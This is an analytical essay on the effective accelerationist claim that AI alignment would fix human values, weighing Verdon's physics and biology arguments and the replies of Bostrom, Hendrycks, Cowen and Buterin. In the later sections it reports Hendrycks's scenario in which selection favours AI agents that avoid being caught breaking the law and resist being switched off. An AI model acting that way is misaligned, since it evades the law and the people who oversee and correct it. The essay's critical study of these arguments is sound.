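# The effective accelerationist objection that AI alignment would fix human values and stop cultural evolution

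## The argument as first stated in 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022. Its adherents believe that technology, including artificial intelligence, should grow faster, and that decentralised competition should steer that growth. They disagree with people who work on AI safety, partly over AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the values that its designers or users intend. They object that if a civilisation builds its present values into very powerful machines, those values will stop evolving, and that a culture which cannot evolve eventually fails.

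The usual case for alignment starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). On that view, a very capable AI would not pick up human purposes merely by becoming capable, so its makers would have to supply them.

The best-known voice of e/acc is Guillaume Verdon, who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded the AI hardware company Extropic. He posted as "Beff Jezos", and few people knew who ran the account until Forbes named him in December 2023 (Mollman 2023, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*). *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reproduces the May 2022 tweet in which he introduced the movement. He wrote the movement's founding text with someone who posts as "bayeslord".

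The name "effective accelerationism" is a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good. Many of them consider extinction caused by AI one of the gravest dangers. In a live Twitter conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen on 3 March 2023, Verdon said that he and his friends had wanted to "troll them a bit" (rough transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*).

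The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, an older current of thought whose most influential writer is the British philosopher Nick Land. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* contrasts two kinds of feedback. A thermostat, or the governor on a steam engine, corrects drift to hold a system steady. Capitalism, in Land's account, is a runaway loop in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other. Land finds no purpose in the loop beyond its own growth, and calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master". Anyone who accepts this contrast will tend to see a device for correcting drift as a brake. Verdon and bayeslord adopted the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, crediting Land in a footnote, but dropped his pessimism. Andreessen summarised Land as describing a machine that had enslaved mankind, and he and Amjad Masad, who runs the programming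 company Replit, agreed that e/acc differs in thinking the machine is good.

### The tenets as an argument

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published their basic thinking in July 2022 as a list of points, which they described as quickly put together. They did not number premises or mark conclusions, but the main line of thought runs like this:

1. *The universe favours matter that captures more free energy.* Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Verdon and bayeslord draw on "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that driven matter can, under stated conditions, tend towards arrangements that absorbed and dissipated more work as they formed. They put it more sweepingly: futures in which matter captures more free energy, and turns it into more entropy, are exponentially more probable.
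2. *Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are cases of this process.* Many copies of an organism use up free energy faster than one does, so the process favours replication. Intelligence adapts on a shorter timescale, by spotting patterns that lead to resources. States and companies are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole.
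3. *Adaptation needs variance*, which here means the spread of different ideas, firms, cultures and technologies that people are trying. The support is a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Verdon and bayeslord's wording, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.
4. *Central control suppresses variance, and it relies on models too simple for a chaotic system.*
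5. *An adaptive system eventually outperforms a static one.*
6. *People should therefore help the process to go faster*, towards what the authors call the technocapital singularity.

The fourth step contains most of the argument's politics and combines two complaints. The first is that planners cannot steer a culture, because their models capture only the first one or two orders of consequences, and their information is incomplete and decays as it travels up a hierarchy. According to Verdon and bayeslord, total surveillance would not solve this, because planners would still have to think in models simple enough for people to read. A corrupt leadership would also corrupt everything beneath it. The second complaint is that planners do damage even when they succeed, because they make a society easier to control by making it more uniform. Both complaints can be true, since a government that cannot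 direct a culture towards a chosen end may still be able to make it more uniform.

In the conversation with Andreessen, Verdon used the pandemic as an example. He said that China set one policy for the whole country and relied on it entirely, while the American states tried different policies and so found a good trade-off between citizens' worries and economic growth sooner. He gave no figures, but the example shows that he uses "variance" to mean separate experiments, run side by side, whose results others can copy.

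Verdon and bayeslord qualify the fifth step by writing that control is counter-productive on "sufficiently long timescales", which allows a rigid system to be ahead for some time. The step also works best where there are rivals. In another footnote they imagine an archipelago of "network states" with different forms of government, competing for members and capital until several workable models emerge. A rigid state there would lose people and money to its neighbours. If a rigid order covered the whole world, the harm would have to come from improvements nobody made or a shock it could not absorb.

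Moving from the fifth step to the sixth requires a value judgement, because a process can be probable without being good. For this judgement, the argument relies on the idea of following the "will of the universe". The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *Where is this all heading?* objects to this move, although its author professes a philosophical affinity for e/acc. The author replies that work is useful only if it is useful to somebody, and that machines could rearrange the solar system into one intricate crystal, a very low-entropy state, for no purpose.

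### Humans, successors and equilibrium

Several of the tenets concern what should happen to human beings and the things they care about. Verdon and bayeslord state that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of life and intelligence. They contrast this with transhumanism, which aims to use technology to improve human beings, and Verdon considers himself a "post-humanist". Their reasoning is partly practical, since most free energy lies beyond the Earth and they think intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach it.

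They then compare human-centred ethics to geocentrism. The view they call anthropocentric is that transhumanism is the *only* moral path, which is a narrower target than admirers and critics sometimes suppose. But the reasoning generalises easily. If every ancestral species had feared the branches that split off from it, they argue, human intelligence would never have appeared, so humans should not fear the next branch. The analogy with ancestral species leaves out whether the older species survives the split, which matters a good deal to that species.

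An obvious worry about handing the future to successors is that they may not be conscious. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing, and many people would see no value in a galaxy of zombies. Verdon and bayeslord reply that zombie intelligence would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage and would lose to conscious minds. They posit that consciousness arises, like a phase transition, once cognition passes a certain scale. They give no evidence that experience makes a mind more efficient, yet this claim is their only assurance that open competition would preserve something worth having. If it is false, anyone who wanted conscious successors would have to select for them deliberately, which is a form of control.

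The last tenet is the closest to the alignment debate. In it, Verdon and bayeslord write that holding humanity and civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would end in disaster and forfeit huge benefits. The text does not name anyone who proposes this.

### From the tenets to an objection to alignment

The word "alignment" does not appear in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon and bayeslord direct their fire at over-regulation, at "anti-AGI factions" within effective altruism (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can) and at "AGI alarmists". What follows is therefore a reconstruction. To turn the tenets into a case against alignment, a reader has to add three premises:

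- Alignment would direct AI systems at the values that people hold at present.
- Some central body, such as a government or a dominant laboratory, would choose those values and impose them.
- The result would last, because the aligned systems would be powerful enough to resist later changes of mind.

The argument follows from these points. Values vary across a civilisation, so they fall under the tenets' call for variance in "all variables of the meta-organisms". A central authority that fixed the values of the most powerful machines would reduce that variance. If the arrangement lasted, the civilisation would become the static system described in the fifth step and lose out in the long run.

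The argument depends on each added premise, and each can be questioned. An AI that does what its current user wants counts as aligned under the definition above, and users want different things and change their minds. Companies might also align their systems to different sets of values, in which case nobody would be imposing one set on everyone. If alignment isn't permanent, it resembles passing a law that favours some values for now but that a later generation can repeal.

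The reconstruction can also end in three different places, and people who repeat the argument often slide between them.

The claim that alignment is impossible draws on the complaint that planners cannot steer chaotic systems. It is hard to reconcile with the worry about fixed values, because if nobody can align an AI, nobody can use alignment to stop a culture from changing. It also needs an argument that one AI system is as hard to steer as a society, since the tenets discuss only societies.

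According to the claim that *alignment is harmful*, a successful method would hold the future to the preferences of the people who happened to be alive when engineers perfected it. This conclusion needs the premises about present values and permanence, but it doesn't require a central planner, because one private firm with a powerful enough machine could have the same effect. It has the uncomfortable implication that a powerful AI that departs from its makers' intentions may be better for the future than one that respects them.

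*Only centrally imposed alignment is harmful.* On this reading, engineers may align AI systems as well as they can, as long as many of them do it for many different customers and no authority sets the values for everyone. This is the most modest of the conclusions and the most consistent with the tenets' strong support for markets. It also gives no reason to object to most technical alignment research.

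### What the founders said about alignment in March 2023

Verdon and bayeslord addressed the subject directly in public conversations the following spring. The surviving transcripts are rough, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the general meaning is clear enough.

The talk with Andreessen on 3 March contains the harshest language. Verdon repeated the point about Fisher, that going fast requires embracing variance and keeping control requires killing it. He told AI developers to "stop neutering your models", though he granted that with more variance, more can go wrong. He then mocked the rationalists, an online community concerned with AI risk, for wanting to finish their research in philosophy, write "one cultural software program", run it once and enforce it perfectly forever. In these early sources, this is the closest either founder came to the charge that alignment would fix human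 values. However, Verdon was criticising a plan for governing civilisation, and he did not call it alignment.

Masad interrupted Verdon to attack the idea that anyone could "align AGI or humans" from the top down. He argued that such a complex system has its own logic, which people can discover only by trial and error. Alluding to the physicist David Deutsch, he added that making an AGI a prisoner of its designers' imagination might be immoral. Later he called AI inherently uncontrollable and was delighted about it. These remarks support the conclusion that alignment is impossible, and they add a moral objection on the AI's behalf that the 2022 tenets do not contain. But Masad did not write the tenets, so his remarks are weak evidence of what they were intended to mean.

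In the same conversation, bayeslord said that rules to control a complex system might work for tomorrow or next week, but that the idea was "laughable" over thousands or millions of years. Bayeslord also traced some of the movement's urgency to Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could devastate civilisation unless governance becomes far stronger. In bayeslord's loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended a world government with predictive policing and a global panopticon. The speakers express fear of that kind of government far more often than they complain about how engineers train AI systems.

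The founders repeated their doubts about the safety movement that month on the podcast Moment of Zen. The show notes for the episode, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, list a segment headed "Why AI safety is the wrong frame". But on 12 March, in a conversation with the musician Grimes transcribed as *grimes v. e/acc*, both men spoke favorably of alignment. Bayeslord saw "nothing wrong with doing alignment work", wanted models to be predictable and to listen to people, and praised the AI company Anthropic for its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Verdon said, "We're probably more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers." He said that as an engineer he of course wanted AI to be aligned and to work for humans, and that it was the pessimists who had given up on alignment.

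Bayeslord and Verdon objected that day to people acquiring power in the name of safety. Bayeslord complained that people seeking regulation had co-opted the vocabulary, and gave the example of requiring a licence to use an advanced chip. Verdon accused large companies of using the safety movement to get rules that would shut out competitors. Grimes had come to tell them that their posts were frightening people, which gave them a reason to sound conciliatory, though bayeslord insisted on having said the same things many times before. Taken at face value, their statements commit them to the third conclusion, that only centrally imposed alignment is harmful. The statements fit less well with the tenets on successor species, because an AI that works for humans is a tool, and a species does not ordinarily expect its tools to replace it.

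The founders favoured alignment but opposed most efforts to guarantee it. A reader's comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, helps explain how they could hold both positions. The commenter thought the two camps differed mainly in whether they believed in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". People who believe in it expect customers to abandon an AI that works against them, so that competition aligns AI without a central plan. This depends on customers noticing the fault and still being able to switch.

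## The physics and biology behind the argument, and the criticism of them

Verdon and bayeslord base their argument on dissipative adaptation, an idea from physics, and Fisher's theorem, from biology. Both come from serious scientific work but hold only under conditions that the tenets leave out.

### Dissipative adaptation

A system dissipates energy when it turns energy that could do work into heat. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) ask whether dissipation can explain why matter sometimes looks adapted to its surroundings, without appealing to genes or reproduction. They imagine a container of many particles touching a heat bath, a reservoir so large that it stays at one temperature however much heat it absorbs. A changing outside force, called a drive, does work on the particles. A pond that takes in sunlight by day and loses heat to the air is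 a rough example.

The derivation starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Pick one exact path that the particles might take, then imagine the film running backwards, with every velocity reversed and the drive replayed in reverse. The relation is:

P(reverse path) / P(forward path) = exp(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward path adds to the heat bath. It equals the heat released divided by the temperature, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. If a path releases no heat, its reverse is just as likely. Suppose friction stops a billiard ball and releases one joule of heat. At room temperature, the chance that the joule will return to the ball and set it rolling again is one in a number with about a hundred billion billion digits.

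Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reverse. To compare two different futures, Perunov and colleagues take a starting state A and two possible outcomes, B and C, write the relation for each, and divide one by the other. After some simplifying assumptions they get:

ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

The symbol Δ now means B's value minus C's, so B is the likelier outcome if the right-hand side is positive. The terms are:

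- **Ω**, the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. Disordered outcomes can come about in more ways, which makes them likelier.
- **R**, the chance of returning to A in the same amount of time. It seems odd that an easy return should make an outcome likelier, but a low barrier helps traffic in both directions.
- **Ψ**, the average heat released into the bath on the way to the outcome.
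- **Φ**, the effect of fluctuations in that heat. An outcome that releases heat reliably beats one that releases the same average erratically.

The tenets' claim about free energy corresponds to Ψ alone. The word "exponentially" has a basis, because if the other terms are equal, extra dissipation multiplies the odds of B by exp(ΔΨ). Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that can hop left or right between two sites. The drive makes the left-hand site and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together, so hopping back to the right is always equally hard. The particle mostly hops left when the barrier is low, and each such hop releases heat. If a hop releases five times the typical thermal energy, a hop to the left is about 150 times as likely at that moment as a hop to the right.

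Perunov and colleagues had to contrive the example to keep the other terms equal. In a second example, the particle can reach the same site by two routes, which the drive pushes out of step with each other. The average heat released is zero, and as the fluctuations grow, the particle crosses less often. They also point out that much of the heat in a driven system can come from futile cycles, in which matter circulates and nothing new forms. They conclude that a system that simply maximised its average dissipation would not be a likely outcome.

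Ψ also measures heat released *while an outcome forms*. A structure could absorb a great deal of work while it forms and then absorb no more, so the formula does not directly favour things that keep consuming energy, as a growing civilisation does. It does not single out life or intelligence either. Perunov and colleagues list sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes among the candidates, and they speculate that one principle covers all of these.

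England's published position is much more cautious than e/acc's use of his work. The revised version of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016), published in Physical Review X, includes a second worked case, in which two types of replicator grow exponentially, but still describes the link to biological evolution as a possible analogy. *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (Marsland and England, 2017) reviews how much anyone can predict with results of this kind. It warns that the averages in them can depend on paths so rare that no experimenter would ever observe one. It also recalls Ilya Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production, an earlier hope for a universal law that other physicists soon found to fail outside a restricted range.

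### From a driven box to the universe

Verdon repeated the strong version of the claim in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He called himself a proponent of England's theory and said that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. In his account, the universe "wants to produce more entropy", and life spreads because it finds pockets of free energy and burns them.

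The most detailed reply to this reasoning is a LessWrong post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*. Its author checked England's derivation, found no mistake in it, and objects only to how e/acc uses it. One of the post's examples is a tree inside an invisible barrier that lets only radiation through. The tree captures sunlight, uses some of it to grow, and eventually gives it all off as heat. If the tree dies, the sunlight falls on bare soil and turns into heat anyway. Both outcomes dissipate roughly the same amount of energy, so dissipation gives no reason to expect a tree rather than bare soil.

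The same holds for a whole planet. Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per unit of area as Earth, and its radius is 0.38 times Earth's. It therefore receives between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much sunlight in total as Earth, yet it has no life. The comparison is a little unfair to Perunov and colleagues, who never claimed that dissipation is enough when the other terms differ, as they certainly do between two planets with different chemistry and temperatures. But it weakens the e/acc reading. The explanation for life on Earth must lie largely in the other terms, and nobody can calculate those for a planet without first doing all the chemistry and biology that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

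The post's other main objection is that the result does not apply to the universe as a whole, which has no drive because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside it does work on it. The result does apply to many parts of the universe, including Earth, which is driven by sunlight. A believer in e/acc could therefore retreat to the claim that some driven parts of the universe tend towards life. This claim is far more modest than a "will of the universe", and it gives no reason to expect that life will spread from the driven parts to the rest.

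The author also asks what would follow if the goal were to produce entropy. Black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars, so anyone who wanted to produce as much as possible from a supply of bacterial nutrients should throw it into one. For any realistic black hole that formed from a star, this produces more entropy than feeding the nutrients to bacteria, however many generations they go through. Verdon and bayeslord can answer that they also wrote of converting free energy into "utility", which a black hole does not do. That is a fair answer, but England's formula does not include utility, so they would have to get their standard of success from somewhere other than the physics.

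Physicists have criticised related ideas in print. In a 2013 paper on self-replication, England derived a lower limit on the entropy that a replicator produces when it copies itself. The limit is ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which it falls back into its original ingredients. Many readers took this to mean that physics ties fast growth to high dissipation, and Perunov and colleagues cite the result when they connect their theory to Darwin. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extends the limit to a population of n replicators and obtains ln(g/δ) + ln n. Since ln n grows without limit, each copy would have to produce infinite entropy, so no real replicator can have both rates constant. Replicators can instead decay into different waste products, but then growth and decay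 are separate processes and no universal law connects their rates to dissipation. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory, and the criticism does not affect the formula for comparing two outcomes, but it removes one argument for the idea that thermodynamics itself rewards fast replication.

Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, used models of biological processes to test whether living things work better when they dissipate more. One model was of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is fuelled by ATP. When they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but kinesin's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. In a model of a daily biological clock, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. These small models of parts of cells don't show how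 a civilisation would behave, but they do rule out a general law that more dissipation means better functioning.

### Fisher's theorem and the value of variance

The tenets use Fisher's theorem, which links the rise in average fitness to the variance in fitness, but they leave out two qualifications. First, only heritable variance counts (strictly, the part due to the additive effects of individual genes), because an advantage that parents cannot pass on does nothing for the next generation. Second, the theorem gives only the change due to natural selection, with other things held constant. Mutation, chance and a worsening environment can lower average fitness while selection raises it.

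Suppose that half of a population has a fitness (average number of surviving offspring) of 1.0 and the other half 1.1, and that offspring are always the same type as their parent. Average fitness is 1.05. Each type differs from the average by 0.05, so the variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. If generations do not overlap, average fitness rises in one generation by the variance divided by the average, which is 0.0025/1.05, or about 0.0024. A direct count gives the same result, since the fitter type makes up 0.55/1.05, or 52.4 per cent, of the next generation, whose average fitness is therefore 1.0524.

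If no new mutations appear, improvement slows toward a stop. After 50 generations the fitter type makes up about 99 per cent of the population, the variance in fitness has dropped to less than 0.0001, and average fitness can never pass 1.1. Competition removes the variance that makes improvement possible, so something else has to supply new variants, and competition can end in uniformity even when nobody interferes. Verdon seems aware of this, since in the interview he defended the death of both companies and people as a way to make room for novelty.

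The theorem also concerns the speed of improvement, not how well a population is doing, and adding less fit types can raise that speed by increasing variance. If a type with fitness 0.5 replaces the type with fitness 1.0, the variance jumps from 0.0025 to 0.09, and average fitness rises by 0.11 in a generation, nearly fifty times as fast as before. Yet the population is worse off, because its average has only climbed from 0.8 to 0.91, and it is heading for the same ceiling of 1.1.

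Fisher's theorem is weak support for protecting a wide range of cultures or ideas, because two cultures that differ in everything except how fast they spread contribute no variance in fitness. A better argument for diversity is that the world changes, and a way of life that does poorly today may be the one that copes with a later disaster. Verdon and bayeslord also make this argument, which doesn't need the theorem, since the theorem sets aside changes in the environment. The argument's strength depends on how likely such shocks are and on the resources needed to keep unsuccessful variants going until then.

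Fitness is also not the same as welfare. Bostrom has observed that a man who wanted to maximise his fitness would donate to sperm banks as often as possible, but hardly anyone regards this as the best human life. For firms or cultures, fitness means success in growing or being copied, and an addictive product can be very fit in this sense.

### From what is likely to what is good

Even if the physics were exactly as Verdon describes it, it would not follow that people ought to promote growth. If growth is inevitable, urging people to help it along is pointless. If people can choose to slow it down, they need a reason to prefer one future over another, and a law of physics does not supply one. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* illustrates the point with a person thrown out of an aeroplane, who cannot choose whether to obey gravity. The post adds that infant death was also natural,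 and people did not feel bound to accept it. A reader's comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is that her body should feed younger living things.

Verdon came closest to an answer when Fridman asked him to compare e/acc with effective altruism. He said that both movements want to do good but disagree about the "loss function", a machine learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimise. He said effective altruists count units of pleasure and suffering. He thought this could lead people to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp, or to spend their lives scrolling through TikTok, which feels good for a while but ends in decay. E/acc instead measures the progress of civilisation by physical energy, which he called objective and hard to game. He rejected GDP as a measure because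 the value of a currency changes.

Fridman then asked whether one should be wary of reducing human life to an equation. Verdon replied that his measure was not rigid, since it described the future only statistically. He compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people may disbelieve in but cannot opt out of, and said that thermodynamics is "there whether we like it or not".

The statistical part of this reply does help him. If physics only makes growth more likely, human effort can still matter, and there is a point in urging people on. But the comparison with gravity works against him. People who understand gravity build aeroplanes and put railings on balconies, and they don't conclude that falling is good. People need to take natural tendencies into account when they plan, whatever their goals are.

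Elsewhere in the interview Verdon states the value judgement openly. He said that the adaptive process brought humanity to where it is, and that "that process is good and we should keep it going", which he called the core thesis. He also said that the options are to grow or die. This second remark suggests a more defensible argument, that people wish to survive and only growing systems survive, so people should pursue growth. This argument does not leap from "is" to "ought", because the wish to survive is already a value. But it requires evidence that a civilisation would perish if it grew more slowly or stopped at some size, and the physics above provides none. The argument also depends on whose survival is meant, since a civilisation could keep growing after all humans had died.

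The e/acc movement objects to fixing values for the future, but it has fixed one of its own by measuring progress in energy. Verdon counts it as an advantage that the unit of energy will not drift. However, energy is not objectively valuable just because it is easy to measure objectively. One of e/acc's aims is to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by energy use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as the Sun delivers to Earth, a Type II uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy. This measure is not hard to game because it counts waste as progress, so a civilisation could climb the scale by running enormous heaters in the desert.

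Verdon could defend his position by pointing to his description of e/acc as a "very thin cultural framework" that others can adapt. On this view, energy is a single broad measure under which thousands of ways of life can compete, and using it does not dictate how people should live. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who wants to align AI with a few broad values and leave the rest open can make it too. If Verdon instead treats energy only as a rough sign of a flourishing civilisation, to be dropped when it misleads, he needs some other idea of flourishing to recognise when that happens.

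### Whether competition keeps what people value

E/acc would not need an independent idea of flourishing if competition reliably preserved whatever makes life worth living. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), published eighteen years before the tenets, gives reasons to doubt this. He calls the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good "Panglossian", after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. He argues that the record of life on Earth is poor evidence for it. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask the question would live on one of the exceptions and see a history of success.

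Bostrom then describes two futures in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing but everything of value disappears. Both involve "uploads", human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to hire specialised modules than to do their own arithmetic, put their own thoughts into words or make their own decisions. Those who keep their minds whole lose out to more efficient competitors. The result is a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody experiences anything. In the second, workers remain conscious, but a life of drudgery proves the fittest, and art, friendship and play die out. Copying intensifies the competition, because a population that can double within days soon outgrows any economy and drives incomes down to subsistence.

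This bears on the claim in the tenets that unconscious "zombie" intelligence would lose to conscious minds, because Bostrom describes a way the zombies could win. He does not claim that they will, and he concedes that mental abilities may work best in bundles about the size of a human mind. He doubts that play and display would survive as signals of quality, like a peacock's tail, partly because advanced beings might not reproduce sexually and could hire auditors to certify their qualities more cheaply. All of this is speculation about technology that does not exist. But Bostrom only needs to show that the bad outcome is possible, whereas Verdon and bayeslord's argument depends on it not happening.

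Bostrom rejects the argument that the outcome would be acceptable because the winners were fitter. He replies that a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter than its victims, and nobody would call that outcome good.

E/acc would find his remedy the hardest part to accept. Preventing every dangerous variant from arising might require a completely static society, and Bostrom rejects such a "fossilized world" as undesirable in itself, much as the tenets do. He would rather change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. Markets would probably not do this unaided, because powerful unconscious agents might rob the others, values could change over the generations, and each person who wanted conscious life to continue could leave others to fund it. A single country could not do it either,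 because it would fall behind rivals that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that if evolution leads to the bad futures by default, only a singleton, a single decision-making body with no effective rival in the world, could prevent them. It might be a democratic world government or even a shared moral code, and he thinks it could leave plenty of room for experiment. Verdon would not trust it to do so, and he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that one of the biggest existential risks was power over AI in the hands of a very few.

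## 2023 to 2026: the argument is applied to culture and AI companies

The 2022 tenets call for variance in culture but do not explain how cultures vary or what AI has to do with it. Verdon gave a fuller account in his December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

### Culture as code

Verdon said that he thinks of culture "almost like code". On the website GitHub, programmers can copy a published project and change the copy, called a fork, without altering the original. People switch to a fork if it works better and lose little if it doesn't. Verdon wants people to treat ways of living like forks, with many subcultures competing for followers. He extended the comparison to AI, where some developers train a language model on a constitution, a written statement of the principles it should follow. Verdon called this the model's "cultural framework" and pointed out that people can share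 it online too.

Training a model to follow a constitution is a form of alignment. A world with thousands of competing constitutions would need a reliable way to do this, since otherwise the models would behave alike despite their different constitutions. So the cultural version of the argument, like the most modest reading of the tenets, is not an objection to alignment techniques, and it gives a reason to worry only if one constitution becomes dominant. Switching constitutions is also harder than the comparison with software suggests. Anyone can copy a constitution, but retraining a model on an altered one requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. This helps explain why Verdon cares so much about open-source AI.

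Verdon explained this danger more clearly when Fridman asked about Elon Musk, who warns about AI and also builds it. Verdon thought Musk had seen that OpenAI might corner the market and gain a monopoly over the "cultural priors" in language models. A prior is what someone believes before looking at the evidence. If people treat a model as their source of truth, Verdon argued, the company that sets its priors can shape their culture and so control them. Musk responded by founding a competitor, xAI, and Verdon approved.

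Competition between AI companies only helps preserve variety if the companies differ. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes how Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, after which Microsoft switched to a new browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI companies that compete for the same customers may also end up with similar constitutions, even if nobody imposes one. Fridman raised another threat to variety, that large numbers of AI accounts could drown out human opinion. Verdon, who wants free speech for language models as well as people, suggested certifying which accounts are human.

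Near the end of the interview, Verdon illustrated how a society could stop adapting by saying that a king who never died would be a problem, and so would a corporation that kept its monopoly forever. An AI with great power and permanent values would resemble that king. But the king does harm only because he is both powerful and permanent, since neither an immortal hermit nor a powerful president who leaves after four years would stop a country from changing.

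### Alignment by customers and courts

Verdon repeated to Fridman that he wants AI systems to be aligned, and said he expects the market to align them. He argued that anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected businesses that have to pay for a system's mistakes to avoid unreliable ones, and auditing firms to appear because buyers want proof of reliability. Fridman read him four proposals from a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Verdon already supported one, liability, and expected the market to provide another, independent audits. He dismissed as arbitrary the proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. He did not respond to the proposal that companies be required to adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models.

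He compares this process to the domestication of wolves into dogs, which he calls "very aligned", and thinks that companies put the same pressure on AI by running the models people find useful. The example supports steering more than leaving things alone, because breeders decided which animals reproduced. They also produced a great variety of dogs, so selecting for human purposes does not have to make everything uniform. But the breeders were smarter than the wolves, and people may not be smarter than future AI.

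Liability works best for ordinary accidents. A company can pay at most what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it no more from causing a global disaster than from causing an accident that would bankrupt it. Verdon also wants "every kid in their mom's basement" to have access to AI, and an individual can do far more damage than they can pay for. Fridman objected that markets suffer from manipulation and poor information, and Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech. When Fridman raised the scale of the possible damage, Verdon responded by pointing to the scale of the possible benefits.

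Fridman also put Hendrycks's argument to Verdon. Hendrycks agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but thinks this is bad news. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks also cites Fisher's theorem and agrees with Verdon that variety makes a population more resilient when the world changes, but they disagree about which variants will outcompete the others.

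Hendrycks imagines that a responsible company tells its AI agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible one tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it tends to do better, and competitors copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. Neither agent needs bad intentions. Hendrycks compares them to male lions, which often kill other males' cubs because lions that behaved this way left more offspring.

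This points to a weakness in the comparison with dogs. Customers choose the AI that *seems* useful, and they may not be able to tell whether an AI that knows more than they do really is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the evolutionary argument, describes a "survival of the most addictive" among products. Verdon also told Fridman that humans and AI make a powerful combination, which AI alone might not displace. Hendrycks grants that AI systems might include humans at first, because varied groups often make better decisions than individuals, but he adds that a jury of adults and toddlers is not more accurate than a single expert.

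In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen criticised Hendrycks on grounds close to Verdon's. He expected people to copy and recommend the AIs that pleased them, and doubted that they generally wanted ruthless assistants any more than ruthless employees. He argued that people could also reward AIs for good work and stop investing in those that shirked. He complained that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had not built a formal model that included these choices.

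The complaint is fair, because Hendrycks shows that selection could favour selfish AIs but doesn't calculate how strong this pressure would be compared with human choice. However, Cowen claims only that AIs will evolve to please people "at least for a while", and Verdon was also describing how things stood at the time. The disagreement is about how long people will keep the power to select AIs, and whether they can recognise a good one. If they lose either ability, values may keep changing, but not in response to what people want. Human culture would then not be free to evolve, even if AI were left unaligned.

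### Choosing a direction

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, shares Verdon's enthusiasm for technology. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) points out that the past century's rise in life expectancy far outweighs even the deaths from the world wars. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm. Hendrycks plays down the harm of delay, but he is answering people who hope to settle the universe, and he calculates that each year of delay would lose them at most a few galaxies. Buterin's estimate is more relevant to people who are ill now.

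Buterin disagrees with the accelerationists because he thinks that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He depicts them as seeing danger behind humanity and utopia ahead. He agrees that the danger behind is real, but he thinks several paths lead forward and some are bad. He does not expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the good ones, so he thinks people must choose them deliberately. In particular, he wants them to develop technologies that protect against the harms of other technologies. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralization" or "differential".

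This is a serious challenge to e/acc, because a measure of how fast civilisation is growing cannot distinguish between two equally fast paths. Under Buterin's proposal, researchers, investors and customers can all favour defensive technology without a central planner, but they need to judge in advance which outcomes are good.

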